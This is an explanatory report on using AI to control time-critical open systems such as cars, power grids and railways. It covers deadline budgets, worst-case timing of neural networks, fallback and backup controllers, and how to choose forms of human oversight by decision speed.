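# AI in control of time-critical open systems: decisions from 50 milliseconds to 50 minutes

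## Systems that act on deadlines in an open world

A time-critical open system is a machine or network that has to act before an outside deadline, in surroundings its designers could not fully describe in advance. Examples include cars in traffic, electricity grids, aircraft, railways and financial markets. Computers have run parts of all of these for decades, mostly with software that engineers wrote line by line and could explain. Operators now give some decisions to artificial intelligence, particularly machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. This report covers AI that controls such systems, not the control of AI, which is the separate problem of keeping a powerful AI from doing what its owners do not want.

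### Deadlines from 50 milliseconds to 50 minutes

A decision is *time-critical* if it loses its value or causes harm when it misses a deadline that the outside world sets. A common teaching example in computer science is a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright. The rod's falling speed determines how fast the computer must respond, however busy the computer is. An airline's booking system has an easier task because it can make customers wait when it is under heavy load.

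Deadlines differ in what happens when a system misses them. TU Dresden's *Real-Time Scheduling* (2026), a university lecture, distinguishes *soft* deadlines, after which a result still has some use, from *firm* ones, after which it has none. Missing a *hard* deadline causes damage, and a related lecture, TU Dresden's *Real-Time Systems*, describes fatal consequences for people or for the thing under control. A traffic forecast that arrives a minute late has missed a soft deadline. A command to brake for a child in the road has a hard deadline, so a rough answer in time is better than an exact one that arrives late.

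The decisions covered here range from about 50 milliseconds to about 50 minutes, a factor of 60,000. The lower end is well under the roughly 200 milliseconds a person needs just to react to a light.

| Decision | Time available | Who or what takes it today |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a short-circuited transmission line | 50 to 100 milliseconds | Protective relay |
| Braking for a pedestrian who steps into the road | 1 to 2 seconds | Driver, with automatic emergency braking behind; in a driverless car, the driving software |
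| Braking a train that approaches a red signal too fast | A few seconds after the warning | Driver, then automatic train protection |
| Pausing trade in a US share stuck at the edge of its price band | 15 seconds | Exchange software |
| Climbing or descending to miss another aircraft | 15 to 35 seconds | Collision-avoidance computer picks the manoeuvre, pilots usually fly it |
| Turning one of two aircraft whose paths will cross too closely | 2 to 10 minutes | Air traffic controller |
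| Bringing a grid back within a critical limit | At most 30 minutes (US rule) | Control-room operators |
| Rerouting trains around a blocked line | 10 to 50 minutes | Dispatchers, with planning software |

These are typical values, and they vary with speed, equipment and country. The 30 minutes for grids is a maximum set by American rules. *Order Granting Clarification* (2008), from the US energy regulator FERC, quotes the definition as the longest time a grid may exceed such a limit before the risk to the wider network becomes unacceptable, capped at 30 minutes. FERC took this to permit an excess only for the limited time after something has gone wrong, while operators are working to end it, and the industry's standards body agreed. Under the standards in FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits* (2011), the reliability coordinator, the organisation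 that oversees a whole region of the grid, is responsible for acting promptly.

Machines already make the fastest decisions in the table, people make the slowest, and the two share those in between. Automation has long been able to act quickly without AI. A protective relay, for example, only compares a few currents and voltages with its settings. AI becomes attractive when the right action depends on recognising a situation for which nobody wrote a rule. No single form of human oversight works across the whole range of deadlines, because a dispatcher has time to approve a new route beforehand, but nobody has time to approve the opening of a circuit breaker.

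### Open and closed surroundings

A welding robot in a cage works in a closed system. Its designers know where each part will arrive and what the arm can hit, and a switch cuts the power if someone opens the gate. A car on a street works in an open system, because nobody can list everything it might meet, such as a wobbling cyclist, a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress that has fallen off a van. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It describes a closed world as one that engineers have fully mapped and modelled, and an open world as one that may contain obstacles, road conditions and vehicles that are new to the system, and where vehicles may behave in new ways. A power grid is also an open system, because its operator has a complete diagram of the network but cannot list all the storms,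 breakdowns and changes in customers' habits that will affect it.

How open a system is depends partly on its designers' choices. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which needs AI to interpret its sensor data among other vehicles and pedestrians but not on an isolated track of its own. Similarly, if a drone is safe anywhere inside a fixed block of airspace, ordinary navigation equipment can detect when it strays and steer it back. Many robots can work inside "virtual cages" of this kind, but a car in traffic cannot, because it shares the road with the things it must not hit.

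Openness also makes timing harder to guarantee. Kopetz (2013) argued in *Introduction to Deterministic Networks* that guarantees about time are possible only in a closed world. In an open one, an unknown number of senders may address the same receiver at once. The network must then hold some senders back or store their messages, and either choice causes a delay with no upper limit that anyone can state in advance. Kopetz was discussing communication networks, so the result does not apply directly to a car or a grid. But the same problem arises wherever the amount of work depends on how many things happen at once. For example, a driving computer has more to track at a crowded junction than at an empty one, but no more time to do it.

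### Why the combination is harder

The National Academies say a car should slow down and leave more room around unknown objects. To do this, it must first detect that something is unfamiliar, and existing machine-learning methods have difficulty determining whether their training covers the current situation. More measurements would help, as would a second opinion from an independent system or a person, but the deadline may leave no time for either.

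On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. By Bloomfield and Rushby's account, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, classified her as "other" at 5.2 seconds and as a vehicle at 4.2. The classification then alternated between the two, changed to a bicycle at 2.6 seconds, was lost at 1.5 and returned to a bicycle at 1.2. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never worked out where she was heading. At a little over 40 miles per hour, the car had to start braking hard roughly 1.5 seconds before impact to avoid hitting her, so it lost about four seconds of usable warning while it reclassified her. A person studying the recordings without time pressure would have understood the scene easily. Bloomfield and Rushby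 say this car combined its sensor data particularly poorly and that better methods are now in use, but they add that nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

Braking hard for every unidentified object creates risks of its own. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the main driving system classifies an object as a cardboard box and would drive over it, but a simpler emergency system detects only an obstruction and slams on the brakes. A car that does this often in dense traffic risks being hit from behind. A system in an open world therefore needs the right amount of caution, and working out that amount also takes time.

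### When stopping is not safe

Many machines can handle uncertainty by stopping. If a railway signalling computer detects a failure, it can turn every signal red, and the trains come to rest. Engineers call this a *safe fallback state*, a condition that the system can reach and hold with acceptable risk when normal operation fails.

A car that stops on a level crossing with a train approaching is not in a safe state, and it would have been better to drive on. An aircraft cannot stop in flight. Something must keep flying it until it lands, and over an ocean the nearest runway may be more than an hour away. On a power grid, generation has to match consumption at every moment, so operators cannot pause the grid while they think. They can disconnect everyone, but that would cause the blackout they are there to prevent, and restarting the grid can take days.

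Even where a safe stop exists, reaching it may be dangerous. In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her under the wheels of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, then pulled over towards the kerb, which is usually sensible after a collision, dragging her for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any set of tests would have included pedestrians being thrown under the wheels.

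A system that cannot reach a fallback must be *fail-operational*, meaning that it keeps working after a failure, even if only crudely. In practice, it needs a *backup controller* that is simpler and more trusted than the AI. The backup must be able to take over before the *last time to decide*, which is the deadline minus the time the chosen action needs to take effect.

### Faults, failures and three strategies

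In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby apply to AI the established vocabulary of the engineers who made airliners and nuclear plants dependable. A *hazard* is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that hazards lie in a system's environment, so whether a program is safe depends on where it will run. The US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself.

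A *fault* is a cause of trouble, such as a broken part or a design mistake. It may produce an *error*, a wrong value somewhere inside the system, and the error may produce a *failure*, in which the system departs from the behaviour that people require or expect. In the Uber crash, the fault was the method of combining the sensors, the error was the pedestrian's missing trajectory, and the failure was the collision. This scheme fits some accidents less well. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many of the worst accidents come from components that each met their specification but interacted in a way nobody foresaw. Their examples include Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Open systems probably suffer more of these accidents, since some of the interacting parties belong to somebody else.

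Engineers can narrow the problem by defining an *operating domain*, the conditions in which the system has to work, such as dry motorways in daylight. They may add a *guard*, a separate and simpler component that checks the AI's actions while it runs and can block or replace them. They also write an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. "Safe enough" is usually defined by a number, such as at most one failure per million demands on the system.

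Designers can deal with faults in three broad ways: avoid them, tolerate them, or recover from the failures they still cause. Most critical systems combine these approaches.

Aviation has relied mostly on avoiding faults, which requires an almost complete understanding of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible at present for machine learning, whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The National Academies note that an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while critical subsystems under current safety standards can have failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is per picture and the second is normally per hour of operation, but converting them to the same unit seems unlikely to close the gap. Some groups still try to avoid faults by making the AI itself trustworthy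 through careful training and examination, and a proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI relies on formal verification. Bloomfield and Rushby call that proposal speculative, but they concede that a car's guard may itself need machine learning to perceive the road, which makes some trust in the AI hard to avoid.

Fault tolerance means catching and correcting an error before it becomes a failure. It is Bloomfield and Rushby's main strategy for AI in physical systems, with guards and backups around a component that nobody fully trusts. It works only where someone has stated precisely what the system must and must not do, because otherwise errors can't be recognised. Such statements are hard to complete in an open world.

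Recovery starts from the assumption that some failures will happen anyway. Good management makes them more likely to be harmless, as when a failed train comes to a halt and staff take it out of service. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term resilience for repairing the damage after a crash and revising the signalling system. They think it suits new technologies where society can accept some failures and learn from them, but they rule it out as a direct answer where the harm is irreversible. Recovery also depends on the time available. Operators with 30 minutes may still devise a remedy that nobody had planned, but at 50 milliseconds the remedy has to be in place already.

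## Working out how much time a decision has

An engineer names the event to prevent, such as a power line dropping out of service or a car hitting a cyclist, and estimates when it will happen if nobody acts. The engineer then subtracts a remedy's *lead time*, the interval between the order and its effect, from that deadline to get the last time to decide. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues apply this rule to power grids in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*.

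### An overloaded power line

Their example is an overload alarm. A line that carries too much current heats up and expands, and after a while protective equipment disconnects it. Suppose this will happen 20 minutes after the alarm, and that the remedy, raising the output of a power station beyond the bottleneck, takes 12 minutes. The last time to decide is then 8 minutes after the alarm. If software needs 3 of those minutes to simulate the remedy and check that it overloads nothing else, a person has 5 minutes to read the result and accept or reject it. (The numbers are illustrative.)

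Those 5 minutes are a small difference between larger quantities, so modest errors can use them up. If the day is hotter than forecast and the line disconnects after 16 minutes instead of 20, the deadline was wrong by a fifth, but the person has 1 minute instead of 5. Using the earliest plausible deadline and the longest plausible lead time is therefore safer than using the best guess for each.

Each remedy also has its own decision deadline. Opening a few switches to reroute the current might take 2 minutes, and disconnecting some customers only seconds. Operators who wait will learn whether the overload will pass by itself, but they can no longer use the power station after minute 8 or the switches after minute 18, and then they can only disconnect customers. Mussi and colleagues distinguish *preventive* actions, which operators plan ahead when they can foresee the problem or the lead time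 is critical, from *remedial* ones, which they take in real time if a fast action is available. One may not be available, because some switches must stay idle for a while before they can operate again.

Railways and air traffic control have the same division. Dispatchers have minutes to respond to an accident, but up to a few hours to reroute trains around a temporary obstruction. Air traffic supervisors can plan for a military exercise one or two hours ahead, but they have minutes to rearrange the airspace when a controller suddenly falls ill.

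### Braking for an obstacle

A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when an obstacle comes into view 30 metres ahead. The brakes can slow it by 7 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 13.8 metres here. That leaves 16.2 metres, which the car covers in 1.17 seconds. Everything that happens before the brakes take effect must fit into that time.

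If the whole response takes 0.1 seconds, the car stops with about 15 metres to spare. If it takes 1.5 seconds, the car is 9 metres from the obstacle when it starts to brake, and hits it at about 29 km/h.

The designer has to share out the 1.17 seconds. One invented but plausible division is this:

| Stage | Work | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Waiting for the next camera image | 0.10 |
| Computing | Detecting the object and confirming it over several images | 0.30 |
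| Deciding | Choosing between braking and swerving | 0.10 |
| Communicating | Sending the command to the brakes | 0.02 |
| Acting | Building up brake pressure | 0.20 |
| Reserve | Late images, a guard's check, a backup's takeover | 0.45 |

Because the brakes need 0.2 seconds to build up pressure and the command takes 0.02 seconds to reach them, the system must decide within 0.95 seconds of the obstacle appearing. If the obstacle appears at 25 metres instead of 30, the budget falls to 0.81 seconds and the reserve to 0.09, so a larger neural network that used the whole reserve at 30 metres would decide too late.

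Speed has a greater effect. With the obstacle again at 30 metres, a car travelling at 70 km/h has only 0.15 seconds left for the decision, while one at 30 km/h has 3 seconds. Slowing down around unfamiliar objects, as the National Academies advise, therefore gives the computer more time to identify them and makes any collision less severe. The driver, whether a person or a program, partly controls how much time there is, but grid operators have less of this freedom once the alarm has sounded.

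### Delay in a feedback loop

Much of control is continuous correction rather than a single decision like braking for an obstacle. The controller repeatedly measures an error and acts on it, and if a correction is delayed, it can increase the error. For example, suppose a lane-keeping system steers right because the car has drifted left. If the correction comes late enough, the car is already swinging back, and the steering pushes it too far to the right. The next correction is also late and pushes the car further left than it first drifted.

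Two numbers determine how much delay a loop can tolerate. The *crossover frequency* is the fastest rate at which an error can swing back and forth and still get a full-size correction. At faster rates, the corrections are too weak to matter much. Engineers measure this frequency in radians per second, and a complete swing is 6.28 radians. Corrections always lag somewhat behind errors, and a lag of half a swing, or 180 degrees, makes them push the wrong way. The *phase margin* is 180 degrees minus the lag at the crossover frequency.

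A fixed delay adds more lag to fast swings than to slow ones, in direct proportion to their frequency. This gives a simple limit:

*largest added delay = phase margin in radians ÷ crossover frequency*

A comfortable phase margin of 60 degrees equals 1.05 radians. At a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second, where a swing takes about 0.6 seconds, the largest delay that can be added is about 0.1 seconds. At 0.001 radians per second, where a swing takes an hour and three quarters, it is about 17 minutes.

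At exactly this limit the loop swings forever, so designers keep the delay below it. The formula also assumes a constant delay, but the delay in AI software often varies. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, warn that neural networks have highly variable output delays, which can make a control system unstable.

The limit of 0.1 seconds is about half the time a person needs just to react to a light. If a person had to approve every correction in such a loop, the loop would become unstable even if every answer were correct. To allow for someone who takes 2 seconds, the designer would have to lower the crossover frequency to about 0.5 radians per second, and the loop could then barely correct any swing with a period shorter than 12 seconds. People can ride bicycles and land aeroplanes because they anticipate, for example by seeing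 a bend before they reach it, but they can't anticipate a disturbance that gives no warning.

A machine therefore has to make the corrections in the fast loop, while a person outside the loop sets the target and the limits. A person can take part in the slow loop if measuring, computing and approving together take well under 17 minutes.

### Why average speed is the wrong measure

A system that makes a decision every 50 milliseconds makes 72,000 an hour. If it misses 0.1 per cent of its deadlines, it is late 72 times an hour, but its average speed hardly changes.

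A single late answer is often harmless. At 50 km/h the car travels 0.7 metres in the 50 milliseconds before the next answer is due. If the misses were independent, two in a row would occur about every 14 hours and three in a row about every 14,000 hours. But they probably cluster, because the cause of a delay, such as an overheated chip or a busy background program, usually lasts longer than 50 milliseconds.

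The figures that developers usually publish give little indication of how long the slowest runs take. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) reports that one neural network on one small computer took 1.23 milliseconds on average, and that only one run in a hundred took longer than 1.28 milliseconds (the 99th percentile). But the slowest of 500 runs took 3.9 milliseconds, and when other programs put a light load on the memory, the slowest of 2,000 took 6.8 milliseconds. Five hundred runs is also a very small sample, equal to 25 seconds of operation at one run every 50 milliseconds.

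Accuracy tests do not detect lateness either. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran an image classifier on the CPU of a small Nvidia computer, then added other work to the machine. The average time per image rose from 14.5 to 104 milliseconds, and the 99th percentile reached 165 milliseconds. A device that processes ten images a second has only 100 milliseconds for each. The classifier's outputs did not change, so an accuracy test would have passed it.

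### Bounding the worst case

Engineers of safety-critical software compare the deadline with the *worst-case execution time*, an upper bound on how long a program can take on a given computer, whatever its input. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) try to establish this bound for software that turns images from a car's six cameras into a three-dimensional map of free and occupied space.

On suitable hardware, the bound on computing time is the number of clock cycles a computation needs divided by the cycles per second. One of Que and colleagues' circuits takes 688,023 cycles to enlarge an intermediate image, which is 3.44 milliseconds per frame at 200 million cycles per second. The calculation works only if the chip always uses the same number of cycles and the network always does the same amount of work, whatever is in the scene. Many networks don't meet the second condition because they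 do less work on easy scenes. Que and colleagues measured one whose slowest frame took 2.75 times as long as its median frame. The ratio was 1.11 for a comparable network with a fixed workload. The first network's times were unrelated to the number of objects in the scene, so testing it on crowded streets would not reliably find its slowest frames.

Most neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of small calculations in parallel and are designed for high average speed. According to *MultiVic* (2025), which proposes a more predictable processor, GPU timing is hard to predict because of how GPUs execute programs and because of competition for shared memory. Several networks sharing a GPU also compete with each other. Running them one at a time makes the timing predictable but wastes capacity, as *DARIS* (2025) notes, while running them together means engineers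 must assume very pessimistic worst cases. In a car's perception system, *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) traces the variation in timing mainly to images of changing size and to out-of-date frames.

The CPU that sends work to the GPU is another source of delay. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, the Nvidia engineers Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) measured a median time of 0.83 milliseconds for a small network. Under background load, its slowest run in 50,000 took 98 milliseconds longer than its fastest. The controlling program had a CPU core to itself but still had to go through shared drivers and memory. The engineers then moved the whole loop onto the GPU, which checked for new data and ran the network without waiting for the CPU. This cut the gap between the slowest and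 fastest runs to under 0.1 milliseconds for all five networks they tested. These measurements don't guarantee an upper limit, and the variation grew again when several loops shared the GPU.

Even a long measurement gives only the slowest time seen so far, which a later frame may exceed. Que and colleagues timed 100,000 frames on several chips, equivalent to almost three hours of driving at ten frames a second. On the Jetson Orin, an Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles, the slowest frame took 4.4 times the median, and the maximum kept rising as the measurement went on. In one run on a data-centre GPU, the slowest frame took 23.6 times the median.

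Swami's GPU version stayed under 11 milliseconds on the same loaded computer, which seems to contradict this. But the GPU and processor versions used different software and numerical precision, as Swami acknowledges, and each test lasted only 5,000 images. GPU timing can be steady for long periods, but engineers lack a way to prove that it will stay steady.

### When the answer is late

If no bound exists, the designer has to decide in advance what happens at the deadline. Que and colleagues use a *watchdog*, a timer that publishes the previous map if the new one is not ready. It first shifts the old map to allow for the car's movement, then marks it as stale. In 300,000 test frames, an output always appeared within 10.2 milliseconds of the deadline.

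This guarantees an output, but the output may be out of date. If a pedestrian steps out after the previous frame, the old map won't show them, however well the software shifts it. The stale mark lets the rest of the system allow for this by slowing down or leaving more room.

Data also age when nothing goes wrong. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h, its measured position is off by 1.4 metres after 0.1 seconds and by 14 metres after one second. Each measurement therefore needs a time stamp showing when the sensor took it, not when the computer finished processing it. A program can then extrapolate the current position or reject the measurement as too old.

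Predictability also has drawbacks. Que and colleagues ran their timing tests on a simpler stand-in workload. Their full system needs about 1.3 seconds per frame on its low-power chip, which is more than the total time available in the braking example. They could calculate a strict bound for only 11.6 milliseconds of that 1.3 seconds.

### Ways to meet a deadline

Most large models are too slow for the shortest deadlines, at least on hardware that fits in a vehicle. The table gives times for four models. *Trailblazer-F* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured SimWAM and DriveWAM, which plan a car's path from camera images. The times for π0.5, which controls robot arms, are from *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026). The time for Alpamayo-R1, an Nvidia driving model that writes out its reasoning, is from *Training Cars to Reason*.

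| Model | Hardware | Time per output |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | RTX Pro 6000, a workstation GPU | 99 milliseconds |
| π0.5 | Jetson Thor | 127 milliseconds |
| π0.5 | Jetson Orin, an older computer | 310 milliseconds |
| SimWAM | Jetson Orin | 1.7 seconds |
| DriveWAM | Jetson Orin | 5.1 seconds |

None of these times is a bound, and they leave out the wait for a new image. If a planner works continuously and takes 0.87 seconds per plan, it can take up to 1.74 seconds to respond to an obstacle that appears just after it has started a plan, because it must finish that plan and then make another. With that delay, the car in the braking example would hit the obstacle at about 38 km/h.

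A faster chip is the simplest remedy, as the two times for π0.5 show, but it costs money and needs electricity and cooling. Another remedy is a smaller model. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, trains large "teacher" models and uses them to train smaller "students" that fit in its cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the students as retaining the teachers' superior performance, but gives no measurements of what they lose. Que and colleagues measured the loss when they stored their network's numbers less precisely to fit it onto the chip. The network kept 92.8 per cent of the original's accuracy score.

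Larger and slower models are not always better. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, a planner called SV-WAM scored 90.2 on a standard driving test and took 0.34 seconds, while AutoVLA scored 89.1 and took 1.31 seconds.

A program can also produce a rough answer early and improve it while time remains. Buttazzo (2024), in *Bridging AI with Real-Time Systems*, explains that ordinary neural networks can't do this because they normally run to the end once they start on an image. An urgent task therefore has to wait for a less urgent one that began first. He describes a method that divides the network into stages. The computer can switch to a more urgent task after a stage, and several stages end with a usable prediction, each more accurate than the last. The system uses distances from a laser sensor to examine the nearest objects first.

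The answer is less accurate when time is short, and the order in which the system considers objects also matters. Distance is quick to measure, but a fast cyclist 40 metres away may be more urgent than a parked car 5 metres away. Buttazzo says fast-moving objects need more frequent attention.

Hu and colleagues reduce the time without shrinking the model. SimWAM starts with a random path and refines it in ten steps, each of which depends on the one before. They add a small network that predicts all ten steps at once. The large model then checks the predictions in parallel and keeps those before the first bad one. On average it accepted 6.8 of the ten, and the time on the Jetson Orin fell from 1.7 to 0.87 seconds with almost no change in driving score. DriveWAM's time fell by a smaller proportion, from 5.1 to 3.7 seconds.

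This improves the average planning time but not the worst case. If the first guess is bad, the large model has to do the other nine steps one after another, and the time spent guessing and checking is wasted, so the slowest plans may take slightly longer than before. An engineer with a hard deadline would still have to allow time for them.

### Pairing a slow model with a fast controller

A growing number of systems run two models at different speeds. The slow model interprets the scene and the goal, and the fast model controls the movement, using the slow model's latest output without waiting for the next. Many developers call the fast model "System 1" and the slow model "System 2", terms borrowed from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists eleven robot designs of this kind.

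In Figure's *Helix*, a system for humanoid robots, a model with 7 billion parameters processes images and spoken or written instructions 7 to 9 times a second. A controller with 80 million parameters moves the robot's upper body 200 times a second, or about 25 times for each output of the large model. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version, which adds a third layer that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. This fits the rule about delay, because balance has the fastest swings to correct.

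Waymo's cars have a similar division. One part combines camera, laser and radar data to react quickly. The other is a slower vision-language model, which connects images with general knowledge. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear, and the slower model can suggest turning around. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that such models are too slow for real-time control and, by themselves, judge space poorly. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car.

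The main drawback is that the fast part acts on old information. If each pass of Helix's large model takes the whole interval between outputs, the information behind an output is about a quarter of a second old by the time the next one replaces it. In other robots the slow model runs only 1 to 5 times a second and the fast one 20 to 50 times, according to *UniFS* (2026), so the information can be up to 2 seconds old. Running the slow model nearly as often as the fast one keeps the information fresher but saves little computing. The rates are closer in *NebulaVLA* (2026), where the planner produces about 10 outputs a second and the controller 20. Figure gives Helix's large model correspondingly older images during training, so that the controller learns to work with late guidance.

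Training of this kind helps with a constant delay, but the slow model's answer can still be out of date when it arrives, so it matters which questions the designer gives it. A fire blocking the road ahead will still be there in 2 seconds, but a pedestrian a metre from the kerb may have moved. Waymo also uses its slow model to interpret a police officer's hand signals, which suits a slow model less well because an officer can change from "go" to "stop" in under a second.

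Electricity grids have long had a comparable structure. Mathur (2026), in *Thinking fast and slow*, classes protective relays as the fast system and the central planning of generation as the slow one. The relays act on local measurements in 16 to 32 milliseconds, while planning takes minutes. He proposes AI agents that would coordinate the two, but has not yet tested the idea. The relays can disconnect a faulty line without a recent message from the control centre, so they still work if the slow system stops. A car or robot with two models does not automatically share this property.

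## Dividing decisions between the machine and people

The time available determines which kinds of human involvement are possible. A designer still has to choose among them, and engineers were working on that choice long before machine learning.

### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ranked ten ways for a person and a computer to share a job. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists options or recommends one, but the person decides. At level 5 the computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves it. At level 6 it announces an action and takes it unless the person stops it. At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. At level 10 its program determines both whether it acts and whether it reports the action.

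In the 1978 wording of level 6, the person learns of the action in plenty of time to stop it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the person only a restricted time to veto. A person with an hour to object has real control, but with two seconds level 6 is hardly different from level 7.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also argued that one number is too coarse to describe the automation of a whole system. They divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. In a grid control room, computers collect the measurements and calculate the state of the network, but people choose the remedy. An aircraft's collision-avoidance computer performs the first three functions, and the pilot usually flies the manoeuvre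 it chooses. A protective relay performs all four.

Each function uses part of the time budget, so automating one can free time for a person to perform another. An operator who would need ten minutes to diagnose an overload from raw measurements may need only two to choose between remedies that software has already simulated. But the operator then sees only what the software has selected, and a faulty measurement can distort the software's results and mislead the operator.

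Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question the scale's predictive value and doubt that it helps in designing highly automated systems. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that such scales focus on who decides and who acts, while most of the failures critics describe arise earlier, when someone has to work out what is happening. Shneiderman (2020) objects to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and recommends a high degree of both. A protective relay arguably has both, because it acts entirely by itself but only on settings engineers have chosen and tested.

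### Five forms of oversight

The more useful questions for a time-critical system are how long an action has to wait for a person and what happens if the person doesn't respond. Five forms of oversight differ on both points.

| Form | What people do | How long the action waits | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Fix the bounds within which the machine may act without asking | Not at all | The machine acts within the bounds |
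| Supervised operation | Watch the machine and intervene if something looks wrong | Not at all | The machine carries on |
| Veto window | Stop an announced action within a stated time | For the length of the window | The machine acts |
| Prior approval | Say yes or no to a proposed action | Until someone answers | Nothing happens |
| Review afterwards | Examine what the machine did, then correct it or change the system | Not at all | The error stands and may happen again |

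Supervised operation doesn't delay the machine, but it works only if mistakes develop slowly enough for someone to notice and correct them. Limits set in advance can work on shorter timescales because nobody has to pay attention when the machine acts. Review afterwards can be combined with any of the other four arrangements.

Veto windows and prior approval may look alike on an operator's screen, but if nobody answers, the machine acts under a veto window and does nothing under prior approval. As an invented example, suppose 2 per cent of a machine's proposals are wrong, failing to take a right action causes 1 unit of harm, and taking a wrong one causes 10. Acting on an unanswered proposal then causes 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units of harm on average, while doing nothing causes 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so a veto window is better. Prior approval becomes better when a wrong action does more than 49 times as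 much harm as failing to take a right one. The machine's average error rate is probably too low for this calculation. Unusual situations make the machine more likely to be wrong and also keep operators busy, so unanswered proposals are likely to include more than their share of wrong ones.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) divides the field differently, into four modes for infrastructure. Its "human-on-the-loop" mode is close to supervised operation, and its "human-in-the-loop" mode is prior approval. In "human-in-command", which the paper recommends for crises, people set goals, safety limits and thresholds for calling in a human, and the AI works within them. For decisions in milliseconds, the paper recommends a fully automated mode and lists the human role as "none". But it also requires this mode to stay within predefined safety constraints, so people still have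 a role in setting those constraints beforehand.

### Four questions for each decision

A designer can choose a form by asking four questions about each decision, rather than about the whole system, because the same control room may handle some decisions that take milliseconds and others that take an hour.

*Is there time for a person to understand the situation and act?* The time available is the last time to decide minus the time the machine needs for its calculations. The estimate of the time required should include noticing the problem, and should assume a tired operator who is dealing with something else. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that to intervene, a person must understand that action is needed and have the means to carry it out. Even a person with plenty of time may not understand the situation. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a language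 model that changes the code of a complex program. People can test the result, but watching the changes as they happen achieves little, because even the program's developers often can't foresee the effects.

*Can the action be undone?* Banks let some fraudulent payments through because they can reverse them later, as Manheim and Homewood point out. In such cases, later review can remedy a mistake. The designer has to consider whether the effects can be undone as well as the action. An operator can restore a district's power within minutes, but that does not help a patient whose breathing machine stopped in the meantime. How quickly someone will discover the error also matters, because a mistake that can be reversed at first may be permanent if nobody notices it for a month.

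How to divide decisions between the machine and people depends partly on how bad the worst error could be, including the harm from failing to act. A designer who considers only wrong actions will add approvals everywhere, and the system will then fail because it does nothing.

A person's approval can improve a decision when the person knows something the machine does not. For example, a dispatcher may have just heard by telephone that a repair crew is on the track. If the person has only the machine's data and less time to study them, approval adds little but delay. Manheim and Homewood describe such arrangements as a veneer of human oversight on an automated process, and Gaube and colleagues add that overseers can introduce errors. When the person has no extra information, an independent computer check may be more useful than a person's approval, although the law sometimes requires an accountable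 person for other reasons.

The answers lead to a form of oversight roughly as follows.

| Answers | Form |
|---|---|
| No time for a person | Limits set in advance, with a guard to enforce them |
| Time for a person; mistakes develop slowly, do little harm and are easy to undo | Supervised operation |
| Time for a person; hard to undo, but doing nothing is usually worse | Veto window |
| Time for a person; hard to undo, a wrong action is worse than none, and the person has knowledge to add | Prior approval |
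| No time for a person, and the worst error is unacceptable under any limits that anyone can state | Keep the decision away from the AI, or change the process to gain time |

Even when there is no time for a person to decide, the other questions still matter because they determine how tight the limits should be. People can also sometimes give the machine what they know beforehand. For example, power companies switch off the automatic reconnection of a line while a crew is working on it.

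### Three decisions at different speeds

Suppose an engineer wants a neural network, instead of a conventional relay, to detect short circuits on a transmission line and disconnect it within 50 milliseconds. Nobody can take part in a decision that fast. It is partly reversible, because a circuit breaker can close again, often within a second or so, and many faults on overhead lines, such as lightning strikes, are over by then. Errors in both directions can be serious, since failing to disconnect can destroy equipment and spread the disturbance, while disconnecting a healthy line pushes its current onto neighbouring lines, which may already be fully loaded. People can control the network's decisions only through limits set in advance. For instance, the network might be free to disconnect sooner than the conventional relay would, but unable to prevent the relay from acting, and a guard might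 block it from opening more than one line in a given area. People can spend weeks deciding whether to accept those limits, and can insist on prior approval.

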